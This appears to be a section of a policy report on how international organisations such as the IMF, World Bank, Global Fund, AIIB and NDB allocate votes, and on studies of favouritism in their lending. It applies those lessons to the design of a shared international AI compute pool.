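The implementers' ten votes gave them little protection from the cuts, because the fund cannot borrow to pay for grants and blocking the cuts would not have produced the missing cash. GFAN (2025) reports that at the board's May meeting, members guided the staff mainly through discussion rather than a series of formal votes, partly because the board had made many essential decisions the previous November. GFAN, which attended as an observer, found it harder than usual to see the reasons behind decisions.

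The next funding round did not restore the money. Donors had pledged $12.64 billion by February 2026, and later contributions raised the total to $12.68 billion, still short of the estimated $18 billion needed. Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations* puts the allocation for 2026 to 2028 at $10.78 billion, the lowest since the 2020 cycle. That is 18% less than the fund had originally promised for the previous three years.

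With less money to divide, the board had to decide which countries to protect. Staff tried to limit the cuts for the poorest countries and those in crisis, and the fund began telling other countries when their support would end. In the 2026 to 2028 cycle, 35 countries will receive their final grants for at least one disease, and 12 more are due to follow in the next cycle. Board members broadly supported giving countries more notice, but several warned that some would not be ready. Regions will keep their seats no matter how many of their countries stop receiving grants, so the gap between Africa's share of the money and its share of the votes will widen if most of those countries are outside sub-Saharan Africa.

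Donors also attach more conditions to what they give. Of the $566 million for catalytic investments in the February plan, $260 million came from the fund's general resources and the rest, more than half, came from private donors. Some board members warned that such gifts can carry restrictions that leave less freedom to support country programmes. In October the board approved the Malaria Impact Accelerator, a new mechanism for attracting large restricted contributions (Global Fund, 2026).

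Implementers can vote against accepting restricted money, but they cannot make a donor give it without restrictions, and refusing the money might leave malaria patients worse off. Contributors to a compute pool could put dependent states in the same position by offering chips only for certain countries or uses. These states might hold half the votes and still control very little compute, unless the treaty required each contributor to give a minimum share of its chips to the pool without conditions.

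## 2006 to 2026: the dispute over IMF quotas and what votes are worth

The Global Fund recalculates every three years which donors have earned seats on its board. The IMF also has a formula for its members' quotas, but the result is only a guide, and quotas don't change until members with 85% of the votes agree. They last agreed on a new distribution in 2010. China's economy has since grown much faster than its share of the votes.

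The current dispute dates from 2006, when members gave extra quota to China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey and began work on a broader reform. The IMF's governors adopted that reform in April 2008. It increased basic votes, which every member receives in equal number, and introduced a new quota formula.

### How equal votes shrank

Each member originally had 250 basic votes, and that number stayed the same while quotas grew. Suppose ten members have 2,500 basic votes between them and 20,000 votes from their quotas, so that basic votes make up 11% of the total. If all quotas double, that share falls to 6%, although nobody has voted to reduce it.

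Basic votes started at 11.3% of all IMF votes, according to *A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University report by Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025). The share rose to about 16% in the late 1950s because new members each brought 250 basic votes while there was no general increase in quotas. Later quota increases reduced the share to about 2% by 2008.

The 2008 reform tripled the basic votes and fixed them at 5.502% of the total. The fixed percentage has mattered more than the tripling. If the IMF had instead given each member a flat 750 votes, basic votes would now make up 2.9% of the total. With the original 250 per member, they would make up 1%.

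Equal votes would shrink as a share of the total much faster in a compute pool that gave one vote per chip. If their share started at 11% and the pool grew as fast as the world's stock of compute, it would fall below 4% after one year and to about 1% after two. The founders could prevent this by setting the equal votes in the treaty as a fixed percentage of all votes.

### What the quota formula measures

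The formula produces a "calculated quota share" for each member from four variables, each expressed as the member's share of the world total.

| Variable | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 50% | Average output over three years |
| Openness | 30% | Payments to and from other countries, averaged over five years |
| Variability | 15% | How much a country's foreign income and capital flows swing around their trend |
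| Reserves | 5% | Official holdings of foreign currency, gold and SDRs |

The formula's GDP figure gives 60% weight to GDP at market exchange rates and 40% to GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The IMF then raises each country's weighted sum to the power of 0.95, which slightly narrows the gap between large and small members, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If one country's weighted sum is 100 times another's, its calculated share is about 79 times as large.

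China's calculated quota share is 14.61%, but its actual share is 6.40%. This gap of 8.2 percentage points is nine times as large as the next largest, India's. The United States has an actual share of 17.43%, compared with a calculated share of 14.78%, and Japan has 6.47%, compared with 4.34%.

Applying the quota formula in full would help few poor countries, although critics often present the dispute as one between rich and poor. Emerging and developing economies have 40% of the votes and produce about 60% of the world's output at purchasing power parity, or less at market exchange rates. But under the formula, sub-Saharan Africa's share of quotas would fall from 3.53% to 2.72%, and Latin America's from 7.92% to 6.46%. The poorest quarter of members would also lose share as a group, because their economies have grown too slowly to keep their current shares.

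The choice of variables also affects which countries gain. Openness counts all payments that cross a border, even if the money is only passing through, so it favours trading and financial centres. Luxembourg would gain 0.41 percentage points from a full realignment, while Indonesia would gain only 0.37. A compute pool that counted chips by location would similarly favour countries such as Malaysia, which host data centres for foreign companies.

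When members raise quotas, they can raise them all in the same proportion, distribute the increase by formula, or give extra to particular countries. Colodenco and colleagues cite an estimate that proportional increases had made up 70% of all quota growth by 2006. Proportional increases are the easiest to agree on because no member's share falls, but they also preserve every existing gap.

Distributing new quotas by formula closes the gaps gradually. Based on the 2024 figures, if members had raised total quotas by half and distributed the whole increase by formula, China's share would have risen from 6.4% to 9.1%. The United States would have had 15.7% of the votes, enough to keep its veto. Sub-Saharan Africa would still have lost, but only about a quarter of a percentage point.

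### Two increases that waited for Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and to move shares towards fast-growing economies. China's share was to rise from about 4% to 6.4%. The United States would keep its veto, and the Obama administration supported the reform, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. It took effect in January 2016.

The next review ended in 2020 without a realignment. Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2023* (2023) blames the United States for blocking one. For the 16th review, Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, proposed raising all quotas in the same proportion. According to Caixin Global's *China renews calls for IMF quota reform* (2025), the governors agreed in December 2023 to raise every member's quota by 50%, which would leave voting shares unchanged and bring total quotas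 to SDR 715.7 billion (about $960 billion).

Even this increase has stalled. The IMF had asked members to consent by 15 November 2024, and many of them needed approval from their legislatures. The American president asked Congress to approve the increase in his budget request for fiscal 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Congress left the approval out of the spending bill it passed in early March 2026, David Lawder of Reuters reported. The U.S. Treasury said in April that it was still committed to getting approval, and in May members extended the deadline again.

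So the United States has held up two increases that its own governments had agreed to and that left its veto intact. A compute pool could face similar delays if large contributors needed their legislatures to approve every change in their share of chips. The treaty could instead include a schedule of contributions that legislatures would approve once, when their countries joined.

The 17th review, due to end in 2028, is supposed to deal with the distribution of quotas. The governors wanted options for a realignment by June 2025. That deadline slipped to spring 2026, and the task shrank to a "set of principles to guide future discussions", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025). The IMF's steering committee of ministers endorsed the principles in April 2026, in a statement that Japan's Ministry of Finance published.

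Under these principles, members will work on a new formula, and quota shares should better reflect the world economy. The IMF also says reforms should be gradual, protect the poorest members' shares and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. China's gap is larger than the entire quota of any country except the United States, so closing it under these conditions would probably take several reviews, each lasting about five years.

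The IMF's 17th quota review cannot finish until the US Congress approves the 2023 quota increase, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026). The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, and that the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members.

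The American position makes an early realignment unlikely. The Treasury wants any realignment to use a new formula and future quota reviews to be based on the IMF's need for money. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that the IMF already had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Without new quotas to distribute, China could gain only if other countries agreed to cut their own quotas.

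### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

These negotiations concern percentages of votes, but a country with 6% of the votes does not necessarily have 6% of the influence. Voting power indices are meant to measure that influence, and the best known is the Banzhaf index. A member is critical to a combination of members if the combination could pass a proposal with that member but not without it. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

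Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51. Three combinations can pass it.

| Combination | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times and B and C once each, so A has 3/5 of the power and B and C have 1/5 each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because each can win only by joining A.

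The threshold matters as much as the votes. If a proposal needs 52 votes, C has no power, and A and B have half each. If it needs all 100, each member has a third of the power.

A member can even gain power while losing votes. Suppose A and B each give one vote to C, so that the three have 49, 48 and 3 votes, and the threshold is still 51. Any two members can now pass a proposal, so all three have equal power, and B's share has risen from 1/5 to 1/3 although it has one fewer vote. Dreyer and Schotter found in 1980 that a proposed change to the IMF's rules would have reduced the voting weights of 38 countries while raising their Banzhaf power.

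Some votes are worth nothing because they can never change the result. In the original six-member European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Certain decisions needed 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could only matter if the other countries' votes added up to exactly 11, which was impossible because they all had an even number of votes.

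### The IMF's votes under different thresholds

Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the Banzhaf index for all 191 IMF members at thresholds from 50% to 87%. The results for the four largest members were as follows:

| | United States | Japan | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% |
| Power at a 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% |
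| Power at an 85% threshold | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.91% |

Under a simple majority, the United States has much more power than its share of the votes suggests, and the other large members have slightly less than theirs suggest. This is because the other 190 countries' votes tend to cancel out. If each of those countries voted by tossing a coin, the American vote would decide the outcome about three quarters of the time.

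Petróczy then looked for the threshold at which power came closest to voting weight. By two measures of the total difference across members, it was 58%, where the United States would have 16.94% of the power. By a third measure, based on the member whose power was furthest out of proportion to its votes, it was 60%. Either threshold would make decisions harder to reach. About half of all possible combinations of members can pass a proposal with a simple majority, compared with about 26% at the 58% threshold and about 20% at the 60% threshold.

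Petróczy suggests that a threshold is easier to change than voting weights, which rest on agreements and economic data. This is true while governments are still negotiating a treaty, but the IMF's simple majority is written into its Articles, and the United States could veto an amendment that reduced its power.

Earlier studies by Dennis Leech also found that, under a simple majority, the United States had a larger share of power than of votes. Leech showed in 2002 that its measured power fell steeply as the required majority rose, and that the 85% requirement made it much harder for the IMF to act. Leech and Leech later calculated that restoring basic votes to their 1946 level would help poorer countries but leave the United States with disproportionate power. They also found that bloc voting within the IMF's constituencies gave Belgium and the Netherlands too much influence. If the European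 Union voted as one bloc, the United States would lose power and small countries would gain it.

### What the index leaves out

The index treats every combination of countries as equally likely. In practice Germany and France vote together more often than Germany and Iran would, and most proposals reach a vote only after members have negotiated broad support.

This assumption explains why Japan appears to have the same power as the United States at the 85% threshold, even though only the United States can block a decision alone. Random combinations of countries seldom reach 85%, and those that do usually have few votes to spare, so losing either country would put them below the threshold. But if members with 95% of the votes support a proposal, it still passes with 88.9% if Japan withdraws its support, and fails with 78.5% if the United States does.

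Some researchers have tried to include countries' preferences in measures of voting power. Aleskerov and colleagues estimated which countries would cooperate from their regional ties, and in later work from their trade with each other. In their 2008 study, the group of countries led by the Netherlands had more power than the United States at an 85% threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the American veto, which suggests that these measures depend heavily on how researchers model alliances.

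A deeper objection is that the IMF's Executive Board rarely votes. If Directors reach consensus by estimating who would win a vote, the index may still describe their bargaining positions. It is less informative if they defer to the United States because of its money, military alliances or expertise. The index is therefore more useful for designing a voting rule than for explaining an institution's past decisions. The founders of a compute pool would not know which countries would be allies in twenty years, but they could at least use the index to check whether some members' votes could never change an outcome.

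### More basic votes, and who would lose

The United Nations and several economists want the IMF to increase basic votes. Colodenco and colleagues calculate what would happen if basic votes rose to 11% of the total, about the original level, or to 14.3%, the most that would preserve the American veto. They compare these increases with redistributing all quotas under the existing formula or a new one.

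| Share of votes | United States | Euro area and Britain | Japan | China | Sub-Saharan Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 16.50% | 25.63% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 4.64% | 8.41% |
| Basic votes at 11% | 15.57% | 24.78% | 5.82% | 5.75% | 5.74% | 8.90% |
| Basic votes at 14.3% | 15.01% | 24.27% | 5.62% | 5.56% | 6.41% | 9.20% |
| Existing formula applied in full | 13.99% | 21.47% | 4.13% | 13.84% | 3.88% | 7.03% |
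| Proposed new formula | 15.03% | 18.19% | 3.98% | 14.04% | 4.65% | 7.90% |

Raising basic votes increases the voting share of members whose share of quotas is below the average of 1/191, or about 0.52%, and reduces it for every member above that. If basic votes made up 11% of all votes, Tuvalu's voting share would roughly double, from 0.03% to 0.06%. Small rich countries such as Iceland would also gain. China's share would fall, and the combined share of Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa would fall by about a third of a percentage point.

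China would therefore have reason to oppose the reform that helps Africa most, since its share is already less than half of what the quota formula gives it. Colodenco and colleagues suggest combining more basic votes with a special quota increase for China. The United States would still have to consent to such a package, and in the 14.3% scenario it would keep its veto by one hundredth of a percentage point.

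Colodenco and colleagues propose a formula that drops openness and reserves, raises the weight of GDP to 85% and leaves variability at 15%. It also narrows the gap between large and small members more than the existing formula does. They designed it to keep the United States above 15% of the votes and China below 15%, because they believed no other result could win approval. Raymond Mikesell also started from the desired result when he designed his 1943 formula, although Colodenco and colleagues state their political conditions openly.

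The new formula would take more than seven percentage points from the euro area and Britain. Together they have enough votes to block it, so keeping the American veto might not be enough to get the formula approved. The figures assume that members would redistribute all existing quotas. If the formula applied only to new ones, as it usually does, the changes would be smaller and slower.

Rapkin and Strand proposed a different solution in 2006. The IMF would count members as well as votes when making decisions, much as the GEF's Council does. Every member would keep its voting share, but the large ones could no longer pass ordinary business without the support of many small ones.

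### Starting another bank

Members that cannot change how an institution divides its votes can also put their money elsewhere. While the 2010 reform was waiting for Congress, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed in 2014 to set up the New Development Bank, and 57 countries, led by China, founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) a year later.

The AIIB weights votes by contribution, as the World Bank does, but gives small members more weight. Under its Articles of Agreement, each member has one vote for every share of $100,000. Basic votes make up 12% of the total, more than twice the IMF's percentage, and each founding member has another 600 votes. At the start, China held 30.3% of the subscribed shares and 26.1% of the votes. The most important decisions, such as amendments and capital increases, need two thirds of the members, holding three quarters of the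 votes. China can therefore block them alone, as the United States can block amendments at the IMF.

The New Development Bank has no basic votes, and a member's votes equal its shares. Each of the five founders subscribed $10 billion and so began with 20% of the votes. Amendments and new members need the support of four founders and two thirds of all votes, so any two founders can block them but one alone cannot. Other countries can join, but none may hold more than 7% of the votes, and the founders together must keep at least 55%.

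Equal votes required equal subscriptions, so South Africa had to subscribe as much as China, whose economy was more than twenty times larger. The founders could do this because members paid only a fifth of their subscriptions in cash, over several years. In a compute pool with the same rule, the amount the smallest founder could contribute would limit everyone's contribution, as Buira argued about the IMF, unless the larger members gave more without getting more votes.

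It is unclear how much the IMF dispute contributed to the creation of the new banks. China also had large currency reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad, and it has remained in the IMF and the World Bank. Both new banks lend mainly for infrastructure, so they compete with the World Bank more than with the IMF. The five founders of the New Development Bank also created an emergency currency fund in 2014, but a member without an IMF programme could draw only 30% of its limit.

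The older institutions have moved few votes in response. The World Bank's latest shareholding review ended in April 2026 without a realignment because too few members supported issuing new shares, according to the Bretton Woods Project. The next review is due in 2030.

A contributor could leave a compute pool more easily than China could replace the IMF, because it could withdraw its chips and offer them to a few chosen partners. Dependent states might gain from being able to bargain with two pools, or they might have to choose one and lose access to the other. But if a global cap on AI development made rival pools illegal, members with more votes than their current contributions justify would have less reason to let a growing contributor's votes catch up with its share.

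## Do votes decide who gets the resources? Studies since the 1990s

Governments have argued over their shares of IMF votes for twenty years. For borrowers, the argument matters most if votes affect where the money goes. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s by comparing which countries receive loans, how large the loans are and what conditions they carry. They have found good evidence that influential members gain when a fund decides case by case. It is much harder to show that a different voting rule would have produced a fairer allocation.

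### Loans for countries that moved towards the United States

The IMF kept its board's discussions secret, so Thacker (1999), in *The High Politics of IMF Lending*, looked for political influence in the board's lending decisions. The data had 746 observations, each covering one developing country in one year between 1985 and 1994. Thacker measured each country's closeness to the United States by its votes in the UN General Assembly on ten to fifteen questions a year that the State Department had called important. A country that always agreed with the United States scored 1, and one that always disagreed scored 0. An abstention counted as half an agreement.

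Countries that moved towards the United States were more likely to get a loan, even after Thacker allowed for their debts, income and balance of payments. An otherwise average country that stayed at 0.5 had a 9.9% chance of a loan. Moving to 0.75 raised that chance to 17.8%, and moving to 0.25 lowered it to 5.3%. Most real shifts were smaller. By the same estimates, switching one vote in ten would have raised the 9.9% chance to about 12.6%.

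Steady allies did less well than countries that moved toward the United States. A country that always voted with the United States had a 14.7% chance, while one that moved from complete disagreement to 0.5 had a 21.3% chance. Thacker concluded that the United States cared more about attracting new allies than about rewarding old ones. From 1990 to 1994, after the Cold War, loyal countries also gained.

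The main weakness is that a shift in a country's UN votes may reflect other changes there. For example, a new government that opens its economy might start voting with the United States and also impress the IMF's economists. Thacker's result held when he added measures of democracy, trade and budget deficits, but no list of controls can rule out every such change. The other large shareholders also tend to vote like the United States at the UN, so a country that starts voting more like one of them usually votes more like all of them.

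It is also unclear how the United States would exert this influence, because it cannot block a loan alone. Thacker suggests that other Directors avoid opposing the United States because they fear it will later obstruct loans they favour, though it would need allies to do so. The United States also exerts some influence before any vote. A former American Executive Director, writing for the Atlantic Council, describes working regularly with counterparts from Africa, the Middle East and Latin America to shape IMF lending in ways that advanced US interests and reduced Chinese influence.

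### The result depends on how researchers measure closeness

Many later studies also used UN votes. Copelovitch and Powers (2021) argue in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* that these votes are a poor guide to which countries matter to the United States, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and their subjects change from year to year. They repeated the test with a second measure, the similarity between a country's treaty memberships and those of the United States. The two measures are only weakly correlated, at about 0.19.

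Their main data covered 159 countries from 1974 to 2014, and they compared each country with itself over time. The table shows what happened when a country was one standard deviation (a common measure of a typical difference) further from the United States. "No clear difference" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome for a country further from the United States | Distance measured by UN votes | Distance measured by treaties |
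|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting an IMF programme in a given year | 3.4 percentage points lower | 5.7 percentage points higher |
| Size of the loan | No clear difference | About 60% larger |
| Conditions attached (weighted count) | 9.8 more | 10.4 more |

Countries started programmes in roughly one of every eight years, so either change in the first row would be large. But the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about who gets a loan. The only finding that holds under both is that countries further from the United States face more conditions.

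The treaty result does not show that the United States lacks influence. Copelovitch and Powers point out that it can help a friendly government directly, for example with a loan or a currency swap between central banks. If it does this before the IMF acts, friendly governments may need fewer IMF programmes. Treaty membership also tends to follow trade, so it may partly reflect a country's economic ties instead of its political importance.

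Copelovitch and Powers also found that closeness to five large shareholders together (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain) was often as good an explanation of IMF lending as closeness to the United States alone. This fits *Master or Servant*, Copelovitch's earlier study of loans to 47 countries from 1984 to 2003, which concluded that the IMF staff's freedom depends on how strongly the largest shareholders feel about a loan and how far they disagree. Copelovitch developed this argument further in work published in 2010. The main difficulty with the argument is that researchers have to infer what governments wanted.

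Records of board meetings provide more direct evidence. *Formal governance matters*, a study of debates up to 2015, found that the same five countries' interventions were related to their trade with borrowers and their aid to them. When the five called for more market-friendly policies in poorer countries, later loans tended to contain more conditions of that kind. The staff may have followed the Directors' wishes, or both groups may have reached the same view of what borrowers needed.

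The five-country result suggests that capping the largest contributor's votes in a compute pool may do little if the other contributors usually agree with that state. A cap like Intelsat's would stop one state from dominating the pool, but dependent states could still face a united group of contributors.

### IMF loans and votes on the UN Security Council

Ten of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council hold their seats for two years. During that time, their votes become more valuable to the United States and other powers, although their economies may not have changed. If IMF support for a country increases while it is on the Council, that is therefore better evidence of political favour than a general link between loans and alliances is.

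Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Global horse trading*, used this comparison for 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. They found that temporary Security Council members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, after allowing for economic and political differences. They also found evidence that these members' programmes had fewer conditions. However, governments campaign for Council seats, and those that win them may also be better at negotiating with the IMF.

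Copelovitch and Powers included Security Council membership in their study and could confirm only part of this. Membership had almost no effect on the chance of starting a programme, changing it by about a tenth of a percentage point. Members had about nine fewer conditions on the weighted count in the version that used UN votes, but the reduction was smaller and no longer clear in the version that used treaties. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different years and starting a programme is not the same as taking part in one. Still, the evidence for easier terms seems stronger than the evidence for easier access.

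How a member votes on the Council also seems to affect the aid and loans it receives. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, examined Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015. American allies that voted with the United States received more aid directly from it. Countries less friendly to the United States received IMF loans when they voted with it. Temporary members that voted against the United States received neither benefit.

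Their explanation, which they call the "dirty work" hypothesis, is that a government may prefer to reward an awkward partner through an institution that looks neutral. A contributor could use a compute pool in the same way, by arranging extra chip-hours for a government that it did not want to supply openly. Publishing each allocation and the reasons for it would make this more difficult, but a favour could still be hard to tell from a sound technical decision.

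### What a seat on the board is worth

Most developing countries share a seat on the boards of the IMF and World Bank, and only some of them get to fill it. In *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, Kaja and Werker (2010) found that a developing country serving on the World Bank's board could expect more than twice as much funding from the IBRD, which lends mainly to middle-income countries.

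Kaja and Werker also examined IDA, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The same board oversees IDA and the IBRD, but the Bank has more discretion over IBRD loans. IDA divides most of its money by a formula based on a country's population, income and performance rating. If a board seat helps a country by giving it influence over individual loans, it should therefore matter more at the IBRD. The doubling they report was in IBRD loans. But the two arms also have different borrowers, so the formula may not be the only reason for any difference between them.

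Countries also don't join the board by chance. A government that expects to need a large loan may try harder to get a seat, and it might have received the loan without one. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, reduced this problem by studying two African constituencies whose members take turns in an order fixed well in advance, so a government could hardly time its turn to coincide with a future crisis.

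Luongo studied these countries from 1980 to 2019, counting a country as represented if it supplied either the Director or the alternate, who can vote in the Director's place. Represented countries had about four more loan conditions a year, a fairly large increase of 0.4 standard deviations. The increase was about the same whether a country supplied the Director or the alternate.

Luongo argues that governments with a seat may have wanted the extra conditions, because they could blame the IMF for unpopular reforms. The clearest increases were in conditions that weakened organised labour or made programmes more popular, for example by supporting green and inclusive growth. Conditions requiring the spending cuts and market reforms that the United States favours did not clearly increase.

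Powerful shareholders may also put more pressure on countries with a seat. Luongo acknowledges that this could explain the overall increase too, but uses the types of condition to argue against it. Luongo also counted years without a programme as years with no conditions, so part of the increase could come from represented countries having programmes more often. The result was broadly similar when Luongo included only programme years. The study measures conditions, not the size of loans, so it doesn't show whether a seat brought more money.

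Representatives do seem to use their position to help their own countries. Executive Directors took part in 10 of 19 negotiations when an African borrower was represented on the board, but in 34 of 196 when it was not. African Directors also spoke nearly twice as long in board meetings about their home countries as in meetings about other members of their constituencies. Edwin Mtei, a Tanzanian who represented the English-speaking African group, wrote in a memoir that he was preoccupied with an IMF programme for Tanzania until it was agreed.

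Votes alone probably do not explain this. The two African constituencies cast only about 3.0% and 1.6% of the IMF's votes in 2024, and an alternate adds no votes to the Director's. Access to staff, early information and the chance to object in person may matter more. A dependent state in a compute pool could therefore gain from a seat even if its constituency had very few votes, but other states in the constituency might lose out as a result. The pool could limit this by requiring representatives to leave the room when the board discussed their own country's allocation, though they could still lobby the staff beforehand.

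### Formulas leave less room for favours

Comparing several institutions can show whether favouritism is stronger where staff and boards have more discretion. Druschke and Nievas examined money for developing countries from the IMF, the IBRD, IDA and the UN between 1945 and 2023. For the first three, they measured each recipient's ties to the G7, seven rich democracies with about 41% of IMF votes. For the UN, they measured ties to the five permanent members of the Security Council.

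In one test, they compared countries that had a defence alliance with any of these powers to countries that had none. In others, they used cooperation agreements from the previous five years on matters such as research or student exchanges. In the last test, they compared elections that removed a government with many such agreements to elections that removed other governments.

| Test | IBRD | IMF | IDA | UN |
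|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence alliance | 80% more money | 177% more | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Each extra cooperation agreement, comparing different countries | 1.7% more | 3.1% more | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Each extra cooperation agreement, comparing each country with itself over time | 1.5% more | 3.8% more | No clear difference | 2.6% more |
| Election that removed a closely tied government, compared with other elections | 36% less | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

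The IBRD shows the most consistent signs of favouritism. The election result is especially useful because a country's geography and history stay the same when its government changes. But in the main calculation, lending barely changed after closely tied governments lost power. The gap arose because lending increased after other governments lost. In the simpler before-and-after comparison that Druschke and Nievas prefer, lending fell after closely tied governments left. They describe their results as systematic patterns, not strict proof of cause and effect.

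None of these tests shows a clear effect for IDA. IDA and the IBRD belong to the same organisation, and rich countries hold most of the votes in both, so weighted voting by itself does not seem to produce favouritism over individual allocations. The formula is a plausible reason for the difference. The raw totals, which unlike the tests do not allow for differences in population and income, are less reassuring. From 2010 to 2023, leaving out China and India, countries with a G7 alliance or trade agreement received 30% of IDA's money but had 19% of developing countries' population.

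A formula can also reflect donors' preferences without favouring a particular country. IDA gives more money to governments that score well on the World Bank's ratings of their policies, so a member that influenced the rating criteria could affect many allocations at once. The tests above might miss this influence if allies and other countries gained alike.

The Global Fund also uses a formula, and its money does not follow votes either. Sub-Saharan Africa has only two of the 20 votes but receives most of the money. The formula may not be the reason, since donors created the fund to fight diseases that are concentrated in Africa, and the region might have received most of the money without it. The GEF's adoption of a formula in the 2000s is also hard to interpret, even though the voting rule stayed the same, because the United States had pressed for the formula to reward well-governed countries.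 If those countries received more afterwards, this could reflect a donor's wishes as much as the loss of discretion over who gets the money.

### Equal votes and small countries

Druschke and Nievas present the UN as a more democratic contrast to the IMF and the IBRD, but their UN results are harder to interpret. The permanent members of the Security Council include the United States, China and Russia, which often favour different governments, so their efforts to steer money could cancel out. Sixty-three percent of developing countries also had an alliance or trade agreement with at least one permanent member from 2010 to 2023, which makes it hard to separate friends from others. When Druschke and Nievas compared each country with itself over time, they found that countries tended to receive more UN money when their ties to permanent members were closer.

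Equal votes can also produce favouritism. The European Union used to give small countries more votes per person than large ones. In the late 1990s, Luxembourg had two votes in the Council and Germany ten, although Germany had about 190 times as many people. Jonathan Rodden found in *Strength in Numbers?* (2002) that countries with more votes per person tended to receive more money per person from the EU budget, after subtracting what they paid in.

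Rodden's comparison covers few countries, and they differed in many other ways. Greece, Portugal and Ireland were small, but for much of the period they were also poorer than the average member, which gave them other grounds for receiving money. The pattern is still what one would expect if governments trade votes for money, because a modest payment is large per person in a small country, so its vote costs less to buy.

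The World Heritage Committee, which decides which cultural and natural sites join UNESCO's list, has 21 member states with one vote each. Countries can serve on the Committee while it considers their own sites. Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues (2016), in *The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making*, compared the Committee's decisions with the advice of its expert advisers and concluded that political influence helped explain the differences. Even with equal votes, members can trade support for each other's sites. But a place on the list is a matter of prestige, and listing one country's site does not leave less for the others, as giving it an hour of chip time would.

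In a compute pool with equal votes, a majority of dependent states could trade favours in the same way, by approving each other's projects even when the chips would do more good elsewhere. Changing who holds the votes would then change who benefits from discretion without reducing it.

*International Financial Institutions and the Promotion of Autocratic Resilience* (Cottiero and Schneider, 2026) found that lenders controlled by authoritarian governments give financial support to other authoritarian governments. This suggests that the United States and the G7 are not alone in favouring friendly governments. However, authoritarian governments may also turn to these lenders because others refuse them or impose conditions they dislike.

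### Why these studies cannot choose a voting rule

Governments considered each organisation's purpose when they chose its voting rule, and that purpose also affects who receives the money. The IMF lends to countries in financial crisis, while UN agencies pay for things such as refugee aid and vaccination. Even if IMF members had equal votes, the IMF's money would go to different countries from the UN's.

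Donors' attitudes also make it hard to isolate the effect of voting rules. Governments that want to direct their money may insist on weighted votes, while those willing to have it allocated by need may accept equal votes. If a fund with equal votes then helped the poorest countries more, the cause could be its donors' intentions rather than its voting rule.

Researchers would learn more from an organisation that changed only its voting rule, but such changes have been rare and often small. IFAD's 1997 reform raised the poorer countries' share of votes only slightly, and because it also rewarded contributions, any later change in lending could have come from extra money. The IMF tripled basic votes, but the United States kept its veto and the rich countries kept their majority.

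Seats change hands more often than voting rules change, so the best evidence concerns representation. Researchers can now also study the third seat for sub-Saharan Africa, which the IMF added in 2024. But it is too recent to show much, and the countries that share it also borrow for reasons unrelated to the board.

The founders of a compute pool could make such studies easier by drawing lots for the order in which states in a constituency fill their seat. Researchers could then compare each state's chip-hours before, during and after its turn, without worrying that the neediest or best-connected states had been chosen to go first. They would also need records of what each state requested, because a state might receive more during its turn only because it asked for more.

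## 2023 to 2026: what AI proposals and new AI bodies say about voting

Since 2023, researchers, UN officials and governments have proposed several ways to share AI compute. Most of the proposals name the groups that should sit on a governing board, but do not specify how many votes each would have or what majority a decision would need. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states agreed to found in July 2026, gives every member an equal vote, but its treaty provides no chips for it to allocate.

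### The UN's plans for a global fund

The idea of a UN fund for AI comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that began work in October 2023. The fund would collect money and in-kind contributions, such as chip time, from governments and companies. It would pay for shared computers on which developers from countries with too little capacity could train small and medium-sized models, for example to advise farmers in their own language. Users would take turns on the machines and pay modest fees. The experts did not intend the fund to guarantee the kind of compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get.

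One proposal called for a board with members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. It did not set the number of seats, reserve any for the countries that would use the computers, or propose a voting rule. It suggested learning from CERN, Gavi (the vaccine alliance) and the Global Fund, but these organisations divide votes very differently. At CERN each member state has one vote, but members must pay towards the budget. The Global Fund gives half its votes to the recipients' side. A country that could pay nothing would have no vote in a pool modelled on CERN, but it could help block decisions in one modelled on the Global Fund.

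It is also unclear whether the board would decide who gets the compute. The fund would send resources through a network of regional centres, and a new AI office at the UN would help arrange access to the centres' machines. The board might therefore vote on budgets while staff at the centres chose the users.

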